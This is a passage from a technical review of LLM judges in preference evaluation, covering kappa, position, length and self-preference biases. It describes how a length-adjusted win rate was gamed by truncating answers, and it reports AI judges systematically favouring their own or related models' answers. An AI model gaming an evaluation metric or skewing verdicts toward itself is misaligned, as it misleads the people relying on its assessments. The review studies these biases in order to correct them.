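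GPT-4 also changed its choice in 51% of cases, excluding ties, when Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries. They averaged the verdicts from both orders, which prevents position from favoring either system. But contradictory verdicts cancel out, so only about half of the comparisons help decide the winner.

GPT-4 judged that one of the small models, trained on summaries by Meta's Llama 2, beat GPT-3.5. The experts slightly favored GPT-3.5, with 28 wins to the small model's 25 across 50 articles, counting ties as a win for both. That difference is too small to establish that GPT-4 was wrong. Its weak agreement with the experts on individual summaries is better evidence against its verdicts.

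There is a reasonable defence of GPT-4 here. The experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time, so there was often no clear preference for a judge to match. Liu and colleagues accept that much of the disagreement reflects differences in taste, and they warn that stricter instructions might produce an artificial consensus. (They describe their 55% as similar to the 65% in the DPO study, but their experts could declare ties more freely, which tends to lower agreement.)

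People can disagree about individual pairs and still prefer one system overall. In the DPO study, two people agreed only 65% of the time, but the raters as a group still favoured DPO. A judge can be useful on such pairs if its errors favour each system about equally, but disagreement among people doesn't explain why GPT-4's errors with the simple prompt mostly went against DPO. Liu and colleagues advise against relying on LLM judges alone, especially for systems of similar quality.

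Shaib and colleagues tested how often automatic judges picked the summariser that people preferred, using 36 comparisons (three pairs of models, three sources of news articles and four questions). GPT-4, given the same instructions as the human annotators, agreed with them in 28 of the 36 (78%). ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, did equally well. Some of the errors may have been on near-ties, because a human win rate of 51% counted as a preference.

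Newer judges still rank models differently from humans. Even in the full tournaments of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, no judge's ranking correlated above 0.51 with Chatbot Arena's. Part of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since Arena visitors ask their own questions while the tournaments used a fixed set. AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 also came from an easier test, in which the models ranged from the original LLaMA, with a human win rate of 6.5%, to GPT-4, with 70%.

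## How much agreement makes a judge a valid stand-in for people?

Studies often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Rafailov and colleagues made this argument for GPT-4 in the DPO paper. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges against the level of agreement between people and placed 27 in its top tier. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the same argument to justify scoring a whole benchmark with LLM judges.

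Human-level agreement alone doesn't establish that a judge is a valid stand-in for people, because two raters can agree often by chance, and a judge that agrees with people on most pairs of answers can still rank systems wrongly.

### Agreement by chance

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate. The chance rate, p_e, is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of A's and B's but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

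In the DPO study, people preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt did so 54% of the time. Raters choosing at random at these rates would both pick DPO in 31% of cases (0.58 × 0.54) and both pick PPO in 19% (0.42 × 0.46), so they would agree about 51% of the time. The observed agreement was 67%, which gives a kappa of 0.33. The same calculation for the other comparisons, all against PPO at a temperature of 0, gives:

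| Kappa | DPO | Supervised model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4 (simple) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Human and GPT-4 (concise) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Two humans | 0.28 | not measured | 0.54 |

With the concise prompt, agreement was much higher for PPO at temperature 1 than for DPO (85% against 67%), but kappa was only slightly higher. The temperature 0 summaries nearly always won the PPO comparison, so random choices made at the same rates would agree 75% of the time. A judge that always picked the temperature 0 summary would have a kappa of 0.

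Kappa supports the claim that GPT-4 matched a second human rater when comparing DPO with PPO. For PPO at temperature 1, GPT-4 looks somewhat worse than a second person by kappa, although the agreement rates were almost equal. But each kappa for this comparison has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference could be chance.

A fixed threshold for kappa would not work either. An agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if both raters split their verdicts evenly, but only 0.40 in this lopsided comparison. The kappa between human raters on the same pairs is a fairer benchmark.

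A judge can agree with a label combined from several experts as often as two experts agree with each other, yet be less accurate than either expert. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judges' kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 fell within the range for pairs of experts. But each judge was compared with a label combined from five experts, which contains less individual error than one expert's label. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and errs independently. Two experts then agree 68% of the time. A judge that is right only 70% of the time would match the majority of five experts about as often.

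### Agreement among 21 recent judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from GPT-4o to models released in March 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. In some runs they checked a single verdict per item against the benchmark's label, and in others they repeated the same comparison or swapped the order of the answers.

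On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

The correction for chance probably explains only about half of the gap between the match rate and kappa. The match rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had a match rate of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement is one third, as Norman and colleagues assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, while a kappa of 0.51 implies about 67% agreement over all comparisons. Including ties would then account for about 18 points of the 34-point gap, and the correction for chance for the other 16. GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench fell by a similar amount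 in 2023, from 85% to 66%, when Zheng and colleagues included ties.

Two people also agree with each other at a kappa of about 0.5 on this benchmark. With ties included and the same assumption about chance, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 on the first questions and 0.5 on the follow-ups.

Newer judges score little better than older ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.45 on MT-Bench, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, had 0.46. This may be because people disagree with each other so much that even a much better judge has little room to agree with them more often.

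### Errors that all favour one system

In the DPO study, the prompt with the higher agreement rate gave the less accurate win rate. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose people compare systems A and B on 100 prompts and prefer A on 55, and two judges each agree with them on 80:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks B where people prefer A | 10 | 18 |
| Picks A where people prefer B | 10 | 2 |
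| A's win rate according to the judge | 55% | 39% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Judge 1 gets the win rate exactly right, while Judge 2 names the wrong winner and has a slightly higher kappa.

Random errors do less harm. If a judge reverses each human verdict with the same probability e, a human win rate of w becomes e + (1 − 2e)w on average. With e at 0.3, a human win rate of 60% becomes 54% and one of 70% becomes 58%. The order stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, so detecting it takes about six times as many comparisons.

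### Ranking systems and judging single pairs

Because random errors average out, a judge can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank systems well. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges and reward models with 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models. On difficult prompts, the reward model Nemotron-4-340B picked the answer people preferred 59.3% of the time. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer, did so 59.8% of the time. But Nemotron's ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking, compared with 0.34 for the baseline's.

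Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. Frick and colleagues also had nine reward models choose preferred answers as training data, tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each set of choices, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on single pairs best predicted how much people liked the tuned model, while its ability to rank existing systems hardly predicted this at all. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a rank correlation of 0.95 on the difficult prompts, yet people liked the model tuned on its choices no better than the original Llama. Nine reward models are a small sample, but the result makes sense because DPO learns from individual pairs.

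A judge that only has to produce a leaderboard might therefore get by with low agreement on single pairs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this with five current judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Each judge saw both orders of the answers, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking matched the human one (Kendall's τ, where 1 is the same order):

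| Judge | Kappa on single comparisons | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The kappas are low partly because of the study's design. Each comparison had only one human vote, which may have been careless or unusual. Han and Kim also excluded human votes for a tie but let the judges declare ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

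Haiku and Flash-Lite show that a judge with a low kappa can rank systems well. Twenty-five of their verdicts were enough to reliably recover the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where that preference was clear. With human votes, eight of the 23 pairs needed samples of 50 or more. The two judges' verdicts were less noisy than individual people's votes.

The other judges show that a judge won't necessarily rank systems well. Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that the median rank correlation would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus did not reliably recover the human preference on eight of the 23 pairs, and Luna failed on 16. Human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth, which looks like a consistent difference from human preferences.

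With nine systems, the drop from 0.89 to 0.67 means four more pairs are in the wrong order. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result.

### Reliability without validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it repeats a comparison, and valid if its verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. Testing reliability is cheaper because it requires no human ratings.

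Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own most common verdict on that pair. Two single runs would match each other less often, probably 76% to 86% of the time. Many pairs got nearly the same verdict every time, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

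The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.51. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes in verdict between runs came from the order. Both judges were small models from the same company, so the results are weak evidence about other judges.

Repeating a comparison reduces random variation but does not remove consistent bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability across repeated runs (0.992) and also the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

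Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, but the judges can share a bias. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, had four judges rank the same systems. Their rankings were almost identical, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984 out of 1, and the paper takes this as a sign of real differences in quality. However, this agreement can't rule out a shared preference for a certain style of legal writing.

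*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on a similar task. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was. The judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does). But each judge's ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

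This conclusion may be too harsh on the judges. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation for raters to agree on, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Taken at face value, an alpha of 0.09 implies that the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, so even a judge that knew the true quality of every analysis would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order, so the judges were at least useful for choosing a prompt.

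Han and Kim tested whether a second judge from another company can confirm a result. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the winner for all 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, and both were wrong about the same one. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree removed all but one of Luna's errors, but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. A second judge can therefore show that the first is unreliable, but two judges that agree may both be wrong.

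On 15.8% of the comparisons in which all three of these judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but the voter may also have picked the worse answer, in which case every good judge would disagree with the vote. One vote per comparison isn't enough to separate these explanations.

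### Are people the right standard?

In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, one model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. A judge that agreed perfectly with these labellers would have a kappa of 1, but it would also favour copied summaries.

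The labellers' choices were understandable. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more. But the researchers also wanted the model to use its own words, and they concluded that the labellers had applied a different notion of quality from the one the researchers intended.

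The paid labellers were themselves standing in for the researchers. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. These rates correspond to kappas of about 0.28 and 0.47, so the labellers would not have met the standard that studies now apply to LLM judges.

Human verdicts are also hard to interpret when more than one answer is defensible. Suppose that one answer is clearly better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the two are equally good in the other 40, where raters must still choose and tend to pick the longer one. Judge X gets all 60 clear cases right and chooses at random in the rest, so it agrees with the raters about 80 times. Judge Y gets only 52 of the clear cases right, but it also favors longer answers and matches the raters on 36 of the other pairs, for a total of 88. Someone choosing a judge by agreement would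 pick Judge Y, even though Judge X is more accurate on the pairs where one answer is better.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows that the choice of judge can depend on how researchers ask for ratings, combine them and measure agreement. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by taking multiple correct ratings into account. In the example, if raters could mark both answers as acceptable, Judge X would score 100 and Judge Y would score 92.

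### Statistical tests for replacing a rater

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished statistically from the experts' agreement with one another. This test is easiest to pass with very little data, because even a poor judge can't be told apart from a good one in a small sample.

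*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a test that places the burden of proof on the judge. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and measures whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters on each item. The judge counts as beating the rater if a significance test shows that the rater's lead is smaller than a margin ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost. If the judge beats at least half of the raters, it may replace them. Unlike a comparison with a majority label, the test holds the judge and the human rater to the same standard.

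A judge can do well on other measures and still fail the test. In *BenGER*, the LLM judge's grades for legal solutions correlated at 0.64 with the average human grade, but the judge beat none of the five graders, even with ε at 0.20. But the test covered only 15 solutions, so even an adequate judge might have failed.

The test also requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each and calculates how well the labels agree before and after replacing one label per item with the judge's. By default, the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, an alpha of 0.30 among the humans may fall to 0.23 when the judge's labels are included,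 but an alpha of 0.90 may fall only to 0.89.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level people share little judgement for a model to match. Agreement among the students in the legal study is below that limit. Agreement among the human raters in the DPO study is above it when they compare DPO with PPO, but at most two people judged each pair, which is too few for the test.

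These tests help someone decide whether a model can label items in place of a person, but they don't check whether its errors favour one system. Counting the disagreements in each direction can show this. In the DPO study, GPT-4 with the simple prompt denied DPO a win that people had given it about 56 times, and gave it a win that people hadn't about 26 times. Chance is unlikely to produce such an imbalance, even allowing for repeated judgments of the same pair. With the concise prompt, the split was about 50 to 39, which is compatible with errors that favour neither side.

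## Which features other than quality sway a judge's verdict?

A judge's errors tend to favour one system when the judge reacts to a feature more common in that system's answers than in its opponent's. Researchers have mostly studied three such features: an answer's position in the prompt, its length, and its resemblance to what the judge would write. Position is the easiest to control because the experimenter chooses it. Length and style are part of the answers, so removing their influence can also remove real differences in quality.

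### Position

The usual test for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer the second time. The net tilt is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first departs from 50%.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 70 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 20, and whichever comes second on 10. The flip rate is 30%. The first position gets 110 of the 200 verdicts, or 55%, so the tilt from an even split is only 5 points. If the flips were split 15 and 15, the tilt would be zero, but the order would still decide 30% of the pairs.

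The study that drew attention to the problem was *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge answers to 80 questions. They compared the chatbot Vicuna-13B with two others:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
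| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, even though the prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 and could give equal scores, so some of the results that changed when the answers were swapped only changed between a win and a tie. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, four results changed with the order, but Vicuna's win rate stayed the same. GPT-4's results changed most often when its scores for the two answers were within a point of each other.

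The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict, and how often this happens varies widely between models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58% and the smallest Llama 2 chat model's on 89%.

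Recent judges are mostly less sensitive to the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the two answers flipped from 3.5% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B, with an average of 9.9%. The average rose to 17.3% on harder questions with objectively correct answers, where GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of pairs but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on only about 2%. Judges can still be inconsistent on close comparisons. In the translation study *FiRE* (2026), GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders for only about 52% to 72% of pairs, depending on the test.

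Norman and colleagues also report a tilt for all 21 of their judges, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's figure would mean that it picked the answer in one position 69% of the time, which doesn't fit its flip rate of 18.9%. If every verdict names a winner, the tilt can't exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen, because each flipped pair gives the favoured position only one more verdict than an even split would.

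Ties may explain the discrepancy. An unbiased judge that declares a tie 20% of the time picks the first answer in 40% of all comparisons. If the calculation keeps ties in the total, this judge gets a tilt of 0.10 without favouring either position. The order of the 21 judges may therefore partly reflect how often they declare ties. The flip rates are safer evidence. Norman and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning of several models, which may have made them more or less sensitive to order than they are in normal use.

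### What shuffling the order fixes

The DPO evaluation showed each pair once in random order, which is the remedy for position bias that needs the fewest judge calls. Suppose a judge decides 70% of pairs on their content, and the tuned policy wins 70% of those. On the other 30%, the judge always picks the first answer. The policy's win rate is then 79% if its answers always come first and 49% if they always come second. With a random order, it is 64% on average.

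Shuffling the order of the responses removes the advantage of coming first, but the measured win rate is still below the 70% that the policy achieves when the judge decides on content. Each pair decided by position now has a random winner, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and shrinks the differences between policies, as other random errors do. This pull is only partly an error, because judges most often change their verdict with the order when the responses are similar in quality, and people may be evenly split on many of those pairs too.

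An experimenter can instead judge every pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as half a win. The expected win rate is again 64%, but random order no longer adds noise. In this example, judging both orders takes twice as many calls to the judge and reduces the variance of the estimate by about a third. Spending the same money on twice as many prompts, each judged once in random order, would halve the variance. Judging both orders is therefore most useful when the set of prompts is fixed or when the experimenter wants to know the flip rate.

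Dropping the conflicts would bring the win rate back to 70%, but only for the pairs where the judge has a stable preference. If one method's answers are often close to the baseline's and another's rarely are, the two methods' win rates would then cover different kinds of prompts.

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of several remedies on the 80 comparisons of Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 initially gave its scores before explaining them, and matched the majority of three human annotators 52.7% of the time, at a cost of $2.00. Asking for the explanation first raised this to 56.5% at the same price. Averaging six such runs in one order gave 60.9%, and dividing the six runs between both orders gave 62.5%, each for $6.38. Those last two results differ by about one comparison out of 80, so most of the improvement came from the explanations and the repeated runs. (The DPO prompts already asked GPT-4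 for a comparison before its choice.)

Having people judge the 20% of comparisons on which GPT-4's runs were least consistent improved the results more, raising accuracy to 73.8%. This cost $23.10, compared with $30 for a single annotator to judge every comparison.

### Length

Length bias is harder to define, because a longer answer may be better. One way to test for it is to have the same model answer the same questions at different lengths. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and its standard answers were the baseline. Against that baseline, GPT-4 Turbo's own concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons, and its detailed answers won 64.3%.

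Claude 2.1 won 15.7% of comparisons with its standard answers and 24.4% with detailed ones. That difference is larger than many differences between models. GPT-4 from June 2023 won 15.8% with standard answers, about level with Claude's standard answers but far behind its detailed ones.

Dubois and colleagues adjust the win rate with a regression. It predicts the judge's preference on each instruction from three terms:

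P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(M + L + I)

M = θ_m − θ_b

L = φ · tanh[(len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s]

I = (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the sum of M, L and I into a probability. M measures how much better the evaluated model m is than the baseline b, apart from the other two terms. L depends on the lengths of their answers, z_m and z_b, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. I allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

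After fitting the regression to the judge's actual verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term L to zero and leave the other terms unchanged. They then average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. This average estimates the model's win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and the win rates of two models compared with each other still add up to 100%.

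In an invented example for one instruction, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so tanh(1) is 0.76. If φ is 0.8, M is −0.2 and I is 0, the sum is 0.8 × 0.76 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.41, and the predicted chance of winning is 60%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the chance is 45%. In this regression, the model's apparent advantage over the baseline comes from its longer answer.

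On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, which combines DPO with best-of-16 sampling, gave answers that were on average 28% longer than the baseline's. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers 44% shorter than the baseline's, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%, eliminating the 19-point gap between the two models. The models that lost the most places were open models that had gone through preference tuning, as one would expect if their developers had chosen methods that did well on AlpacaEval.

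The adjustment costs almost nothing because it reuses the judge's existing verdicts. But estimating each instruction's difficulty requires verdicts on many models, which a researcher comparing two policies on a new task wouldn't have.

Dubois and colleagues compared their ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The adjustment raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive but could be due to chance. The correlation was already high, which left little room to improve.

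Developers can still exploit length after the adjustment. The concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers had adjusted win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%, a gap of about 10 points, down from 41 before the adjustment. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single DPO-tuned model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

The regression can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the truncated answers' poor results to their length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. GPT-4's win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ, the length coefficient, reduced it to 12.2%.

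### When length carries information

A cheater is an extreme case of a more general problem. If a model writes longer answers on exactly those questions where it can give more useful information, the regression may attribute part of that usefulness to length. The adjusted win rate then penalises the model for giving more information.

The adjustment also assumes that users would want to compare the answers at equal length. But a recipe that is shorter because it leaves out half the steps is a worse answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many queries have no well-defined expected length. It proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, so that both the model and the judge have that information.

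People often prefer longer answers too, apparently about 60% of the time on the difficult Chatbot Arena prompts that Frick and colleagues used. A judge that ignored length might therefore agree with people less often. If a win rate is meant to predict human preference, the relevant bias is how much more the judge favours length than people do.

With the simple prompt in the DPO study, GPT-4 favoured length more than people did. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena after the adjustment suggests that the judge in AlpacaEval also favoured length too much. But neither result shows that the whole effect of length should be removed. A researcher with human verdicts on the same pairs as the judge's could fit the regression to each set and compare the values of φ.

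### Has length bias disappeared?

Norman and colleagues report that answer length had almost no effect on the verdicts of any of their 21 judges. For each judge, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. They interpret this as a large fall in length bias over the past two generations of models.

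The measurement covers only MT-Bench and a single prompt template, so it can't show whether the bias would return with another wording. Yagubyan found that an equivalent rewording of the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases he tested. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the result holds for other tasks and prompts.

A simple correlation also mixes length with quality. If the longer answers in a test set are somewhat worse on average and a judge favours length, the two effects can cancel out and give a correlation of zero, although the judge is biased. Dubois and colleagues' regression is meant to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

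The correlations are also surprisingly small. Even if length and verdict were unrelated, chance would typically move a correlation based on 2,391 comparisons about 0.02 away from zero. The judges saw the same answers, so their results aren't independent, but it is odd that all 21 are so much closer to zero than that. If people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, as in the Arena votes, the correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins is about 0.2. A judge that agrees with people reasonably well should show some of this relationship, unless the MT-Bench answers are very different from those in the Arena.

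One possible cause is how the calculation combines the two orders. When the answers change places, the sign of the length difference must change too. If it doesn't, a judge that picks the longer answer in both orders contributes one positive and one negative value, which cancel out, so the most consistent judges would appear to have no length bias. This is only a guess, but the unusual values are a reason to recalculate the correlations before concluding that current judges no longer favour length. Repeating the test with concise and detailed versions of the same model's answers would be more convincing.

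### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own text, or a related model's, more than the quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues studied this by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that people had also summarised. The three models compared pairs of summaries without being told who had written them. In a separate test, they had to identify their own.

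All three models favoured their own summaries. Comparing two judges' verdicts can show, even without human ratings, that something other than quality must be involved. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, the two figures can't both be the true win rate, because they add up to more than 100%. This comparison doesn't show which judge is wrong or by how much.

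GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. After Panickssery and colleagues trained them on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. Models that became better at recognising their summaries also favoured them more, in a roughly linear relationship. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

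They also labelled the summaries with their sources and sometimes swapped the labels. With the labels swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name on one of the two datasets, even though another model had written it. On the other dataset, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

### Familiar text or familiar author?

Judges may favour their own text because it is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested this using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. The judges favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them.

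Later results suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped answers by perplexity and compared how judges treated their own and other models' answers within each group. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. Among the most familiar answers, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions, so familiarity may account for nearly all of the bias in health but much less of it in programming. On the programming tasks, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

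*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge selections instead of free text, to remove clues from writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness. But labelling identical items as the judge's own or another model's changed their scores, which familiarity can't explain.

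Judges in an ordinary win-rate comparison don't see which model wrote each answer, so labels matter less there. But hiding the names doesn't guarantee fairness. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, and seven of the eight judges still favoured themselves when there was no scoring rubric. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family, by about as much as they favoured their own.

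### When is the preference justified?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the study looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

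When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics problems, its preference was justified about 97% of the time. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. For example, if its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs with exactly one correct answer, and it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, about 97% of its choices in its own favour are correct.

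A strong judge can therefore be accurate overall and still almost always prefer its own answer when that answer is wrong. This matters when it evaluates models as good as itself, because its own answer is then wrong in a larger share of the pairs where the two models differ. Chen and colleagues found that writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced this unjustified preference but required more computation per comparison.

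The 86% still doesn't prove that the judge favours an answer because it wrote it. A model that gets a problem wrong has trouble recognising the correct solution, and might prefer the same wrong answer from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this using the judge's behaviour on comparisons that don't include its own answer. In reproductions of four influential studies, the judge's uncertainty about the task accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. With this control, half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some bias remained.

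This is good evidence against the idea that judges prefer answers mainly because they wrote them. Win rates can still be misleading, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as a policy will overrate it whether or not it recognises the text. The remedy depends on the cause, since rewriting the answers in another style may hide the author but won't help when the judge mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

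A judge's preference for its own answers doesn't always change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when it was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 28.2% when Claude was. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. These models differed a lot in quality, so the result is weak evidence about how judges would rank closely matched ones.

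### Preference leakage

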